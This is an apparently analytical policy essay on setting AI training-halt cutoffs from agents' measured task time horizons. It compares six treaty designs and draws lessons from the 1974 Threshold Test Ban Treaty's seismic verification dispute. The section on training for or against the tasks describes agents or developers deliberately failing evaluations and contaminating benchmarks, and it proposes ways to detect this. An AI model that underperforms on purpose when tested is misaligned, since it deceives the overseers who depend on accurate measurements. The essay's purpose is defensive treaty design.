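The uncertainty in D affects the date more than the uncertainty in H once the cutoff exceeds about four times the present horizon. For a cutoff of two working weeks, the uncertainty in H spreads the date over 7 months and the uncertainty in D over less than 4. The two spreads are about equal for a working month (160 hours). For a working year, the spread from H is still 7 months, but the spread from D is almost 20.

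Some measurements are uncertain by more than a factor of two. Claude Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours covers almost four doublings. With D at 4 months, the lower end would put the 40-hour crossing in February 2027, and the upper end would put it in November 2025, before the model existed. States considering a cutoff near the best current horizon should therefore spend their money on more and longer tasks, which improve the estimate of H. More tasks help much less with a distant cutoff, because the main uncertainty there is whether the trend will last.

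*METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth. It puts the pre-2024 rate at about threefold a year, or a doubling every 7.6 months. If growth returned to that rate in January 2027, agents would reach an 80-hour horizon at almost the same time as on the current trend, but they would reach 2,000 hours in late 2029 instead of May 2028. In the original AI 2027 scenario, growth is faster, and agents complete tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027, about five months ahead of the current trend.

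### The cost of halting too early or too late

Choosing the wrong task domain can cause a larger error than mismeasuring the horizon. A twofold error in the software horizon moves the date of a halt by about 4 months. Using software tasks when the danger is the replacement of office work moves it by about 25 months, the gap between September 2026 and October 2028.

During those 25 months, people would keep the models they already had but lose whatever better ones could have done. That loss could include further savings on software. In a McKinsey survey cited in *The Customer Is the Builder*, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey doesn't show how much those organisations saved, and nobody has a good estimate of what two years of better models would be worth in medicine or science.

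An early halt could also weaken the agreement. Governments that saw no sign of the danger would have a reason to leave, and if they left, a later halt might be harder to negotiate. A halt can be lifted, but if companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during it, the first training run afterwards could produce an unusually large jump in capability.

The opposite mistake is to base the cutoff on computer-use tasks when the danger is automated AI research. If software horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months until computer use reached 40 hours in October 2028, they would be about 4,900 hours by then, or two and a half working years. That is far longer than any task METR has, and horizons on real research would probably be shorter. But even if the extrapolation is ten times too high, agents would be completing three-month research projects before the duty to stop took effect.

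A halt that comes L months late lets the horizon grow to 2^(L/D) times the cutoff, where D is the horizon's doubling time in months. At the current pace, a six-month delay would let it grow to 3.2 times the cutoff. If AI research doubled the pace again and D fell to 1.8 months, the same delay would let it grow to ten times the cutoff. The states would also have less time to notice their mistake.

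The benefits lost by halting too early grow roughly in proportion to the number of months, while the capability gained by halting too late grows exponentially. This favours halting early when the danger is automated AI research, because more capable agents directly speed up further research. The argument is weaker for the replacement of office work, because firms take years to change how they work and governments can still regulate firms' use of existing models. It is also weaker for anyone who accepts Naam's view that benchmark horizons are weak evidence about real research, since on OpenAI's own tasks a 40-hour cutoff is still more than four doublings away.

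## Choosing the tasks and writing them into the agreement

Even with horizon figures, states need a rule for when training stops. They could rely on one task suite, combine several, or leave the decision to experts. This choice matters as much as the cutoff, because an agent that triggers a halt under one rule can fall far short of the cutoff under another.

### One agent under six designs

Suppose the best agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours on general software tasks, 10 hours on cyber tasks, 6 hours on AI research tasks and 30 minutes on computer use. Suppose also that the cutoff is 8 hours in every domain and that each horizon doubles every four months. Real agents' abilities are typically uneven in this way.

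| Design | What inspectors find | Halt now? | Date of the halt | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general software suite | 12 hours | Yes | 2.3 months ago | Early |
| One AI research suite | 6 hours | No | In 1.7 months | Disputed, or late |
| Separate cutoffs, any triggers | Software and cyber above 8 hours | Yes | 2.3 months ago | Early |
| Separate cutoffs, all required | AI research and computer use below 8 hours | No | In 16 months | Late |
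| Weighted average | 4.4 hours | No | In 3.5 months | Disputed |
| Expert panel guided by benchmarks | Two horizons above, two below | Depends on the vote | Unknown | Late or disputed |

The average in the table is the equally weighted geometric mean of the four horizons, which is the fourth root of their product. The earliest and latest dates are more than 18 months apart. If the agent had to meet all four cutoffs, its software horizon would be 192 hours, or almost five working weeks, by the time of the halt.

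### A single suite

The general software suite has the best data. METR's measurements go back to models from 2019, so states could adopt this design soonest and predict most accurately when models will cross the cutoff. But many of its tasks, such as converting one data format into another, have little to do with any danger, and an agent could reach a 12-hour horizon on them while people still make all the difficult decisions in AI research. Its defenders can reply that better coding alone speeds up research well before full automation, which is a good argument if states fear automated AI research but not if they fear the replacement of office work.

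A suite limited to AI research is easier to justify, because its tasks are samples of the work that states are worried about. Its main weakness is its small size. If an agent solves half of 20 tasks near the cutoff, its success rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. At a slope of 0.6, that is a factor of about 1.7 in the horizon, so the invented agent's 6-hour horizon could easily be 10 hours.

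States could fix this by paying for more tasks. With 80 tasks, the factor falls to 1.3. Three successful human attempts at each of 80 eight-hour tasks would cost about $290,000 at $150 an hour, or twice that if half of all attempts failed.

Deciding what the tasks should test is harder. Research judgement is difficult to score automatically, so states would argue over the results of any task that tests it. Agents are also bad at such tasks, so training would be halted later if the suite included many of them.

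### Several cutoffs

The agreement could set a separate cutoff for each danger, and passing any one cutoff would trigger the halt. Cyber tasks could then have a shorter cutoff than research tasks, and an agent that passed the cyber cutoff would trigger the halt even if it were weak at office software.

Using more suites also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of four suites has a 10% chance of wrongly putting an agent above the cutoff, and the errors are independent, at least one will do so 34% of the time. Requiring a second test on fresh tasks would reduce this to about 4%, but it wouldn't remove errors that both tests share, such as overestimates of how long the tasks take humans.

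States could also attach a different duty to each cutoff, since a halt on training does little against cyber attacks. For example, they might have to restrict access to a model that crosses the cyber cutoff, but stop training when a model crosses the research cutoff.

Starting the halt only when AI meets every cutoff suits a state that accepts the bottleneck argument that people remain necessary until AI has the last skill a job needs. False alarms would be very rare, which could make the design acceptable to governments reluctant to sign at all. But one weak domain can delay the halt indefinitely, and a developer could ensure this by never training its agents to use a computer screen.

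Supporters of this design could reply that the delay in the table comes from using an eight-hour cutoff for every domain. With a one-hour cutoff for computer use, the halt would come in 4 months instead of 16. That solves the problem of scale but not of deliberate neglect, so this design is a poor choice for automated AI research.

### An average or a panel

A weighted average gives negotiators a single number and lets errors partly cancel. If four horizons are each typically off by a factor of 1.7, and their errors are independent, their geometric mean is typically off by a factor of 1.3.

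States can get the result they want by choosing the formula. An ordinary average of the invented agent's horizons is 7.1 hours, just below the cutoff. If software and AI research count for 40% each and the other two for 10% each, the ordinary average rises to 8.25 hours and training stops. The geometric mean with the same weights is 6.5 hours, and training continues.

An average can also hide a serious danger in one domain. If the agent's cyber horizon rose from 10 hours to 100, the equally weighted geometric mean would still be only 7.7 hours. States could add a maximum for each domain, which would make the average much safer to use, but they would then have to negotiate those maximums as well as the weights.

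In the last design, a panel of experts decides whether agents have crossed the line, using benchmarks as evidence. The panel could also consider investment, economic data, the pace of research inside companies, and signs that an agent had cheated or failed on purpose. No formula can take all of this into account, and the panel could also respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the states signed.

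The panel would also be slow and political. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China are the first members of the governing Executive Council. A panel appointed by two rivals could easily deadlock on the invented agent, because each side could cite two of the four horizons.

A default rule would reduce this risk. Training could stop for a month as soon as any horizon passed its cutoff, and resume only if two-thirds of the panel voted to lift the halt. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, two of the treaty advocates whom Scholefield and colleagues review, favour this approach for AI safety generally. A false alarm would delay developers by one month. Without the default, horizons would grow by about 19% each month that the argument lasted.

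### What the states would bargain over

Suppose only the developer whose agent crosses the cutoff has to stop. State A's best agent has a horizon of 12 hours on software tasks and 6 on AI research tasks, while State B's has 7 hours on software and 9 on research. With an eight-hour cutoff, only A's developers would have to stop if the agreement used software tasks, and only B's if it used research tasks. Each state therefore has a reason to argue for the tasks on which its own agents have shorter horizons.

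The conflict is much milder in a halt agreement, where one crossing stops everyone, because either suite would stop both states. The states could still disagree about when the halt should come. A leader that expects to extend its lead wants tasks that its agents do poorly on, while a rival that expects to fall further behind wants tasks that the leader's agents do well on.

States could also make concessions that the public wouldn't notice. If the agreement measured tasks by how long they take maintainers instead of newcomers, an "eight-hour" cutoff could mean 40 to 144 hours on METR's scale. A government that had negotiated this looser definition could still present the cutoff to its public as strict.

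States should therefore agree on the rules for choosing tasks before they negotiate the cutoff. Ideally they would do so before anyone had tested agents on the tasks, so that no state could be sure which rules favoured it. This would reduce the bargaining but not end it, because developers would still have a good idea of their agents' strengths.

### Training for the tasks, or against them

Developers currently have commercial reasons to score well on benchmarks. Under a halt agreement, a developer that wanted to continue its work would have a reason to score badly, while a state that was behind might want one of its models to cross the cutoff so that the halt would stop the leader.

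Both kinds of manipulation could have large effects. Suppose a suite consists of eight-hour tasks and the slope is 0.6:

| What the developer does | True horizon | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the agent on the answers to a quarter of the tasks | 3.9 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Makes the agent fail a quarter of the tasks it could pass | 16.4 hours | 7.5 hours |

In the first row, the agent's true success rate is 35%. It now passes a quarter of the tasks from memory and 35% of the rest, for a total of 51%. In the second row, the true success rate is 65%, and deliberate failures lower the measured rate to 49%.

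Keeping the tasks secret makes it much harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it offers little protection against deliberately low scores. An agent that can tell it is being tested can fail a task it has never seen, and a developer can leave a whole kind of work out of training without knowing the exact tasks.

Publishing the tasks also lets every state check that the instructions make sense, that the human times are plausible, and that the scoring program accepts correct work, and it lets outside researchers repeat the measurement. A government asked to stop a large industry would reasonably want to see the evidence. If the tasks were secret, a state that disliked the result could claim they were unfair, and nobody could prove otherwise without publishing them.

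The tasks also wouldn't stay secret for long. Inspectors would probably run the agents on a developer's computers, where the developer or its government could record every task. States should therefore use each secret task in only one round of tests. Inspectors would draw the tasks from a sealed reserve and publish them after the result, so that states could examine the evidence. Replacing thirty 16-hour tasks each year would cost about $430,000 in human attempts, assuming three successful and three failed attempts per task.

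Using both kinds of tasks would help inspectors detect manipulation. An agent that solves 80% of the published tasks but only 40% of new ones of the same length has probably seen the answers. If it solves 40% of the treaty's tasks but 80% of similar work for paying customers, inspectors should suspect deliberate failure. They could then briefly train a copy of the model on a few such tasks, because the model should recover a hidden skill faster than it could learn a new one.

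### The 150-kiloton limit as a precedent

States have tried before to enforce a numerical limit they could measure only indirectly. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. That is the explosive energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the two sides arrived at the 150-kiloton limit. The director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the proposal to 150 because the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least that much. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the negotiators most likely chose 150 because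 it interfered least with the American weapons programme.

The limit didn't take effect until 31 March 1976, which left both sides almost two years to test larger weapons. The United States used the time to test designs at roughly two to seven times the limit, and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. A halt agreement with a similar delay would encourage developers to start their largest training runs before the deadline.

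#### How geology caused a dispute

Each side monitored the other from abroad by recording seismic waves. To turn the size of a wave into an explosive yield, American analysts used a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants from tests of known yield. The bias correction allows for the rock beneath each test site. Calculating a horizon requires a similar conversion, from success rates on tasks to hours of human work, and the result depends on the choice of tasks much as the yield estimate depended on the rock.

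Analysts had derived the American formula mainly from explosions in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, explains why it didn't work in Kazakhstan. The rock deep under Nevada is hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy. The rock under the main Soviet site is old, cold and solid, so the same explosion produces a larger signal abroad. The United States had seen this effect on its own territory in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

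When the limit took effect, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. In 1977 its scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed correcting, but to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. If the rock doubled the apparent yield, correcting for half of the effect on the logarithmic scale would still make a legal 150-kiloton test look like about 210 kilotons. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

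Contemporaries disagreed about whether the accusations were correct. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that a pattern of Soviet tests at one site strongly suggested violations, and that the Carter administration introduced the correction instead of confronting Moscow. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that failing to account for the geology had led to false charges of cheating.

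The evidence supports Evernden and Marsh. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, and that the same methods put a similar number of American tests above it. All of them were within the scatter expected if both countries were complying. Van der Vink directed that study, so it and his later history aren't independent. But Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, also found the pattern of Soviet tests consistent with compliance.

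#### How calibration helped

The negotiators had foreseen the problem. The treaty's original protocol, reprinted in *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976), required each side to give the other the yields of two past or future tests from every geologically distinct testing area. The yields had to be as close as possible to the 150-kiloton limit and at least a tenth of it. Analysts could then have worked out what an explosion at the limit looked like in each area.

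But the protocol tied this exchange to ratification, and the United States didn't ratify the treaty for many years. The dispute about measurement became a reason not to ratify, and without ratification the states didn't exchange the data that could have settled it. According to van der Vink and Paine, they finally exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

That year each country also let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions on site. At the American test, cables beside the bomb, Washington's preferred method, measured 155 to 163 kilotons. Distant Soviet instruments measured 140, the planned yield, according to the Soviet news agency TASS. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the success of these joint experiments led to ratification in December 1990.

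A halt agreement should therefore require calibration before the cutoff takes effect, whether or not every parliament has ratified it. Each state would run the same suite on the same few models, compare results and explain the differences. The physicist David Hafemeister, who worked on the ratification of this and two other treaties, concludes in *Summing Up* that settling such questions early makes them much less political during ratification.

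The dispute also shows why the agreement must say which estimate counts. American officials treated the uncertainty in seismic estimates as an opportunity for Soviet cheating. At the time they described the estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. But a country that tested at 300 kilotons would have had only a 1-in-40 chance of appearing to comply with the 150-kiloton limit, and an equal chance of appearing to exceed 600. Likewise, a developer whose agent had twice the permitted horizon couldn't count on measurement error to hide it, especially if the developer exceeded the limit with several models.

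Combining methods would have helped as well. If each method is accurate to a factor of two, two independent methods together are accurate to a factor of 1.6, and three to a factor of 1.5. The same arithmetic applies to horizons from separately written suites in one domain. Combining suites doesn't remove a systematic error, such as using slow reference workers for every suite, just as extra seismic readings couldn't remove the effect of the rock.

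Van der Vink and Paine blame much of the delay on a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether the treaty was verifiable opposed further limits on testing. Van der Vink and Paine favoured such limits themselves, but their concern is reasonable. An expert panel on AI should therefore exclude people who work for or own shares in AI developers, and probably officials who depend on those developers for military systems.

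### Where the comparison fails

An agent's horizon is defined only relative to a set of tasks and the people timed on them. Calibration can therefore make two task suites give matching horizons, but it can't show that either is right. Nuclear test yields are different because a bomb has a yield whether or not anyone measures it. Scientists at a test site can work out that yield from radioactive debris and use it to correct the formula that estimates yield from seismic signals.

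The bias in Kazakhstan also stayed the same from one test to the next, because it came from the rock. A developer, however, can change how an agent performs on the treaty's tasks with a few weeks of training, so states would have to repeat the calibration for as long as the agreement lasted.

Bomb designers could plan a test to stay below 150 kilotons, with some error. Developers can't predict a new model's horizon nearly as well, so some would cross the cutoff by accident. The nuclear treaty came with a sensible understanding about accidents, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations but wouldn't count as violations. This rule works less well for AI because, unlike an explosion, a model that crosses the cutoff still exists afterward, and its owner can copy it or use it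 to build the next one.

Errors also have different consequences. Testing continued under the nuclear limit, and between 1976 and 1990 the United States carried out about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. A wrong estimate led to an accusation, whereas under a halt agreement it would stop an industry in every member state or fail to stop it in time. A halt agreement therefore needs better measurements than the test ban had.

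### Clauses for the agreement

The following clauses are for an agreement with an eight-hour cutoff aimed at automated AI research. An agreement aimed at a different danger would need a different first clause and some different numbers.

1. *The suite consists of research and engineering work on AI models that one skilled person can complete at a computer.* Without a definition like this, the domain can shift whenever someone adds tasks. METR attributes part of the change in its trend between TH1 and TH1.1 to updating its tasks without rigid selection criteria.

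2. *Any state may submit tasks. The technical body admits a task only if it belongs to the domain, a person has completed it, and testers have tried and failed to cheat the scoring program. It decides before any agent attempts the task.* The last rule stops states from selecting tasks by which agents fail them. The suite should have at least 20 tasks in each doubling of length from 2 to 64 hours, or 100 in all, and pass the five checks for a meaningful horizon.

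3. *Each kind of work counts in proportion to the time that AI researchers spend on it. The weights stay fixed until the next version.* A survey of researchers in several countries would be hard for one state to manipulate. Similar tasks should share a weight, so that a state can't gain influence by submitting many variations of one problem.

4. *Human times come from professionals with about five years' experience who are new to the code. The technical body recruits them openly in at least four countries, pays a fixed fee per task, and uses the geometric mean of at least three successful attempts.* Waiting time, such as the hours a training run takes without supervision, shouldn't count.

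5. *An annex fixes the pass marks, testing software, spending limit and method of fitting the curve. A pass obtained by cheating is void, and inspectors repair the task and run it again.* A developer may have tools that make its agent perform better, so inspectors should test the agent with both the standard tools and the developer's own and use the higher result. When METR changed its testing software, two of five models did significantly worse on the old tasks, apparently because their prompts and tools suited them less well. On the new suite the differences were very small for the three models it compared.

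6. *States contribute equal shares of the secret tasks. Inspectors draw tasks by lot for each test and publish them afterwards.* The technical body should publish a digital fingerprint of each sealed task, a short code computed from its text, so that anyone can later check that nobody altered it.

7. *Developers submit every model above an agreed training size, including unreleased models, and submit it again if they continue training it.* Voluntary measurement isn't enough. METR warns that because of its limited capacity it may skip some releases entirely.

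8. *The halt begins when the central estimate exceeds the cutoff in two tests on separately drawn tasks. Inspectors complete the second test within 30 days of the first.* If states instead required the whole confidence interval to lie above the cutoff, and the true horizon could be half the estimate, the halt would come one doubling later, or about four months. If they acted as soon as the top of the interval passed the cutoff, it would come four months too early.

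9. *From signature until calibration is complete, no developer may start a training run larger than the largest one already finished.* This prevents a rush like the one before the 150-kiloton limit took effect. Inspectors can enforce it by counting computing operations, without measuring a horizon.

*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974), the full text of the test ban, includes a 1990 protocol that replaced the original and has useful precedents for several of these clauses. The protocol let each side take its own measurements on the other's territory when a test's planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons. If a country conducted fewer than two such tests in any of the first five years, the other side could still measure two of its largest tests. A halt agreement could likewise let inspectors test the strongest models every year, even when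 none was near the cutoff, so that the inspectors would have experience before any decision depended on their measurements.

Under the 1990 protocol, if the arrangement of a bomb made the standard measurement unreliable, the other side could also demand a comparison test with a standard arrangement. Similarly, inspectors could require the developer of an unusual agent, such as a team of many models working at once, to test one of those models with ordinary tools as well.

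### Moving to a new version of the suite

Agents will outgrow any suite within a few years. METR called TH1.1 nearly saturated the month after releasing it. The technical body should therefore start writing the next version as soon as it adopts the current one.

The 1990 protocol required 12 months' notice before the first explosion at a new test site. That would be far too long here, since horizons would grow eightfold in a year if they double every four months. Scholefield and colleagues report that one proposal for limiting training compute would have the states meet at least once a year, while another suggests revising the limit as often as every couple of months. A body that can change the tasks every two months could keep up with AI, but it could also effectively change the cutoff without asking the states.

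The best safeguard is to run the old and new suites on the same models and restate the cutoff so that it marks the same level of ability. For each model, inspectors divide its horizon on the new suite by its horizon on the old one. They then multiply the old cutoff by the geometric mean of these ratios to get the new cutoff.

Suppose an agreement had set a four-hour cutoff on TH1. The table gives the restated cutoff for different choices of models, based on METR's published figures for TH1 and TH1.1.

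| Models used to link the suites | Average ratio | Restated cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 only | 1.11 | 4 hours 26 minutes |
| GPT-5 only | 1.55 | 6 hours 12 minutes |
| Five models from 2025 | 1.23 | 4 hours 54 minutes |
| The same five and two GPT-4 versions from 2023 | 0.96 | 3 hours 51 minutes |

The choice between the first two rows shifts the halt by about two months, so one model isn't enough. The old GPT-4 models shouldn't count, because their horizons were under ten minutes and they provide almost no information about a four-hour cutoff. A reasonable rule would use at least five models whose old horizons were within a factor of five of the cutoff. Even then, the five ratios in this example vary enough that the restated cutoff could be off by about 20% in either direction.

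States should choose the linking models before they see the new results, because a state that knew the ratios could argue for whichever models gave it the date it wanted. Developers would have to keep those models available and unchanged. The old suite and cutoff should stay in force until the technical body has restated the cutoff, so that no state can suspend the agreement by objecting to the new version.

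A state could still block a new version of the task suite in the hope that the old one would become useless. The agreement can remove this incentive by treating saturation of the suite as crossing the cutoff. The halt would then begin if an agent solves more than 80% of the longest tasks and no newer version is in force.
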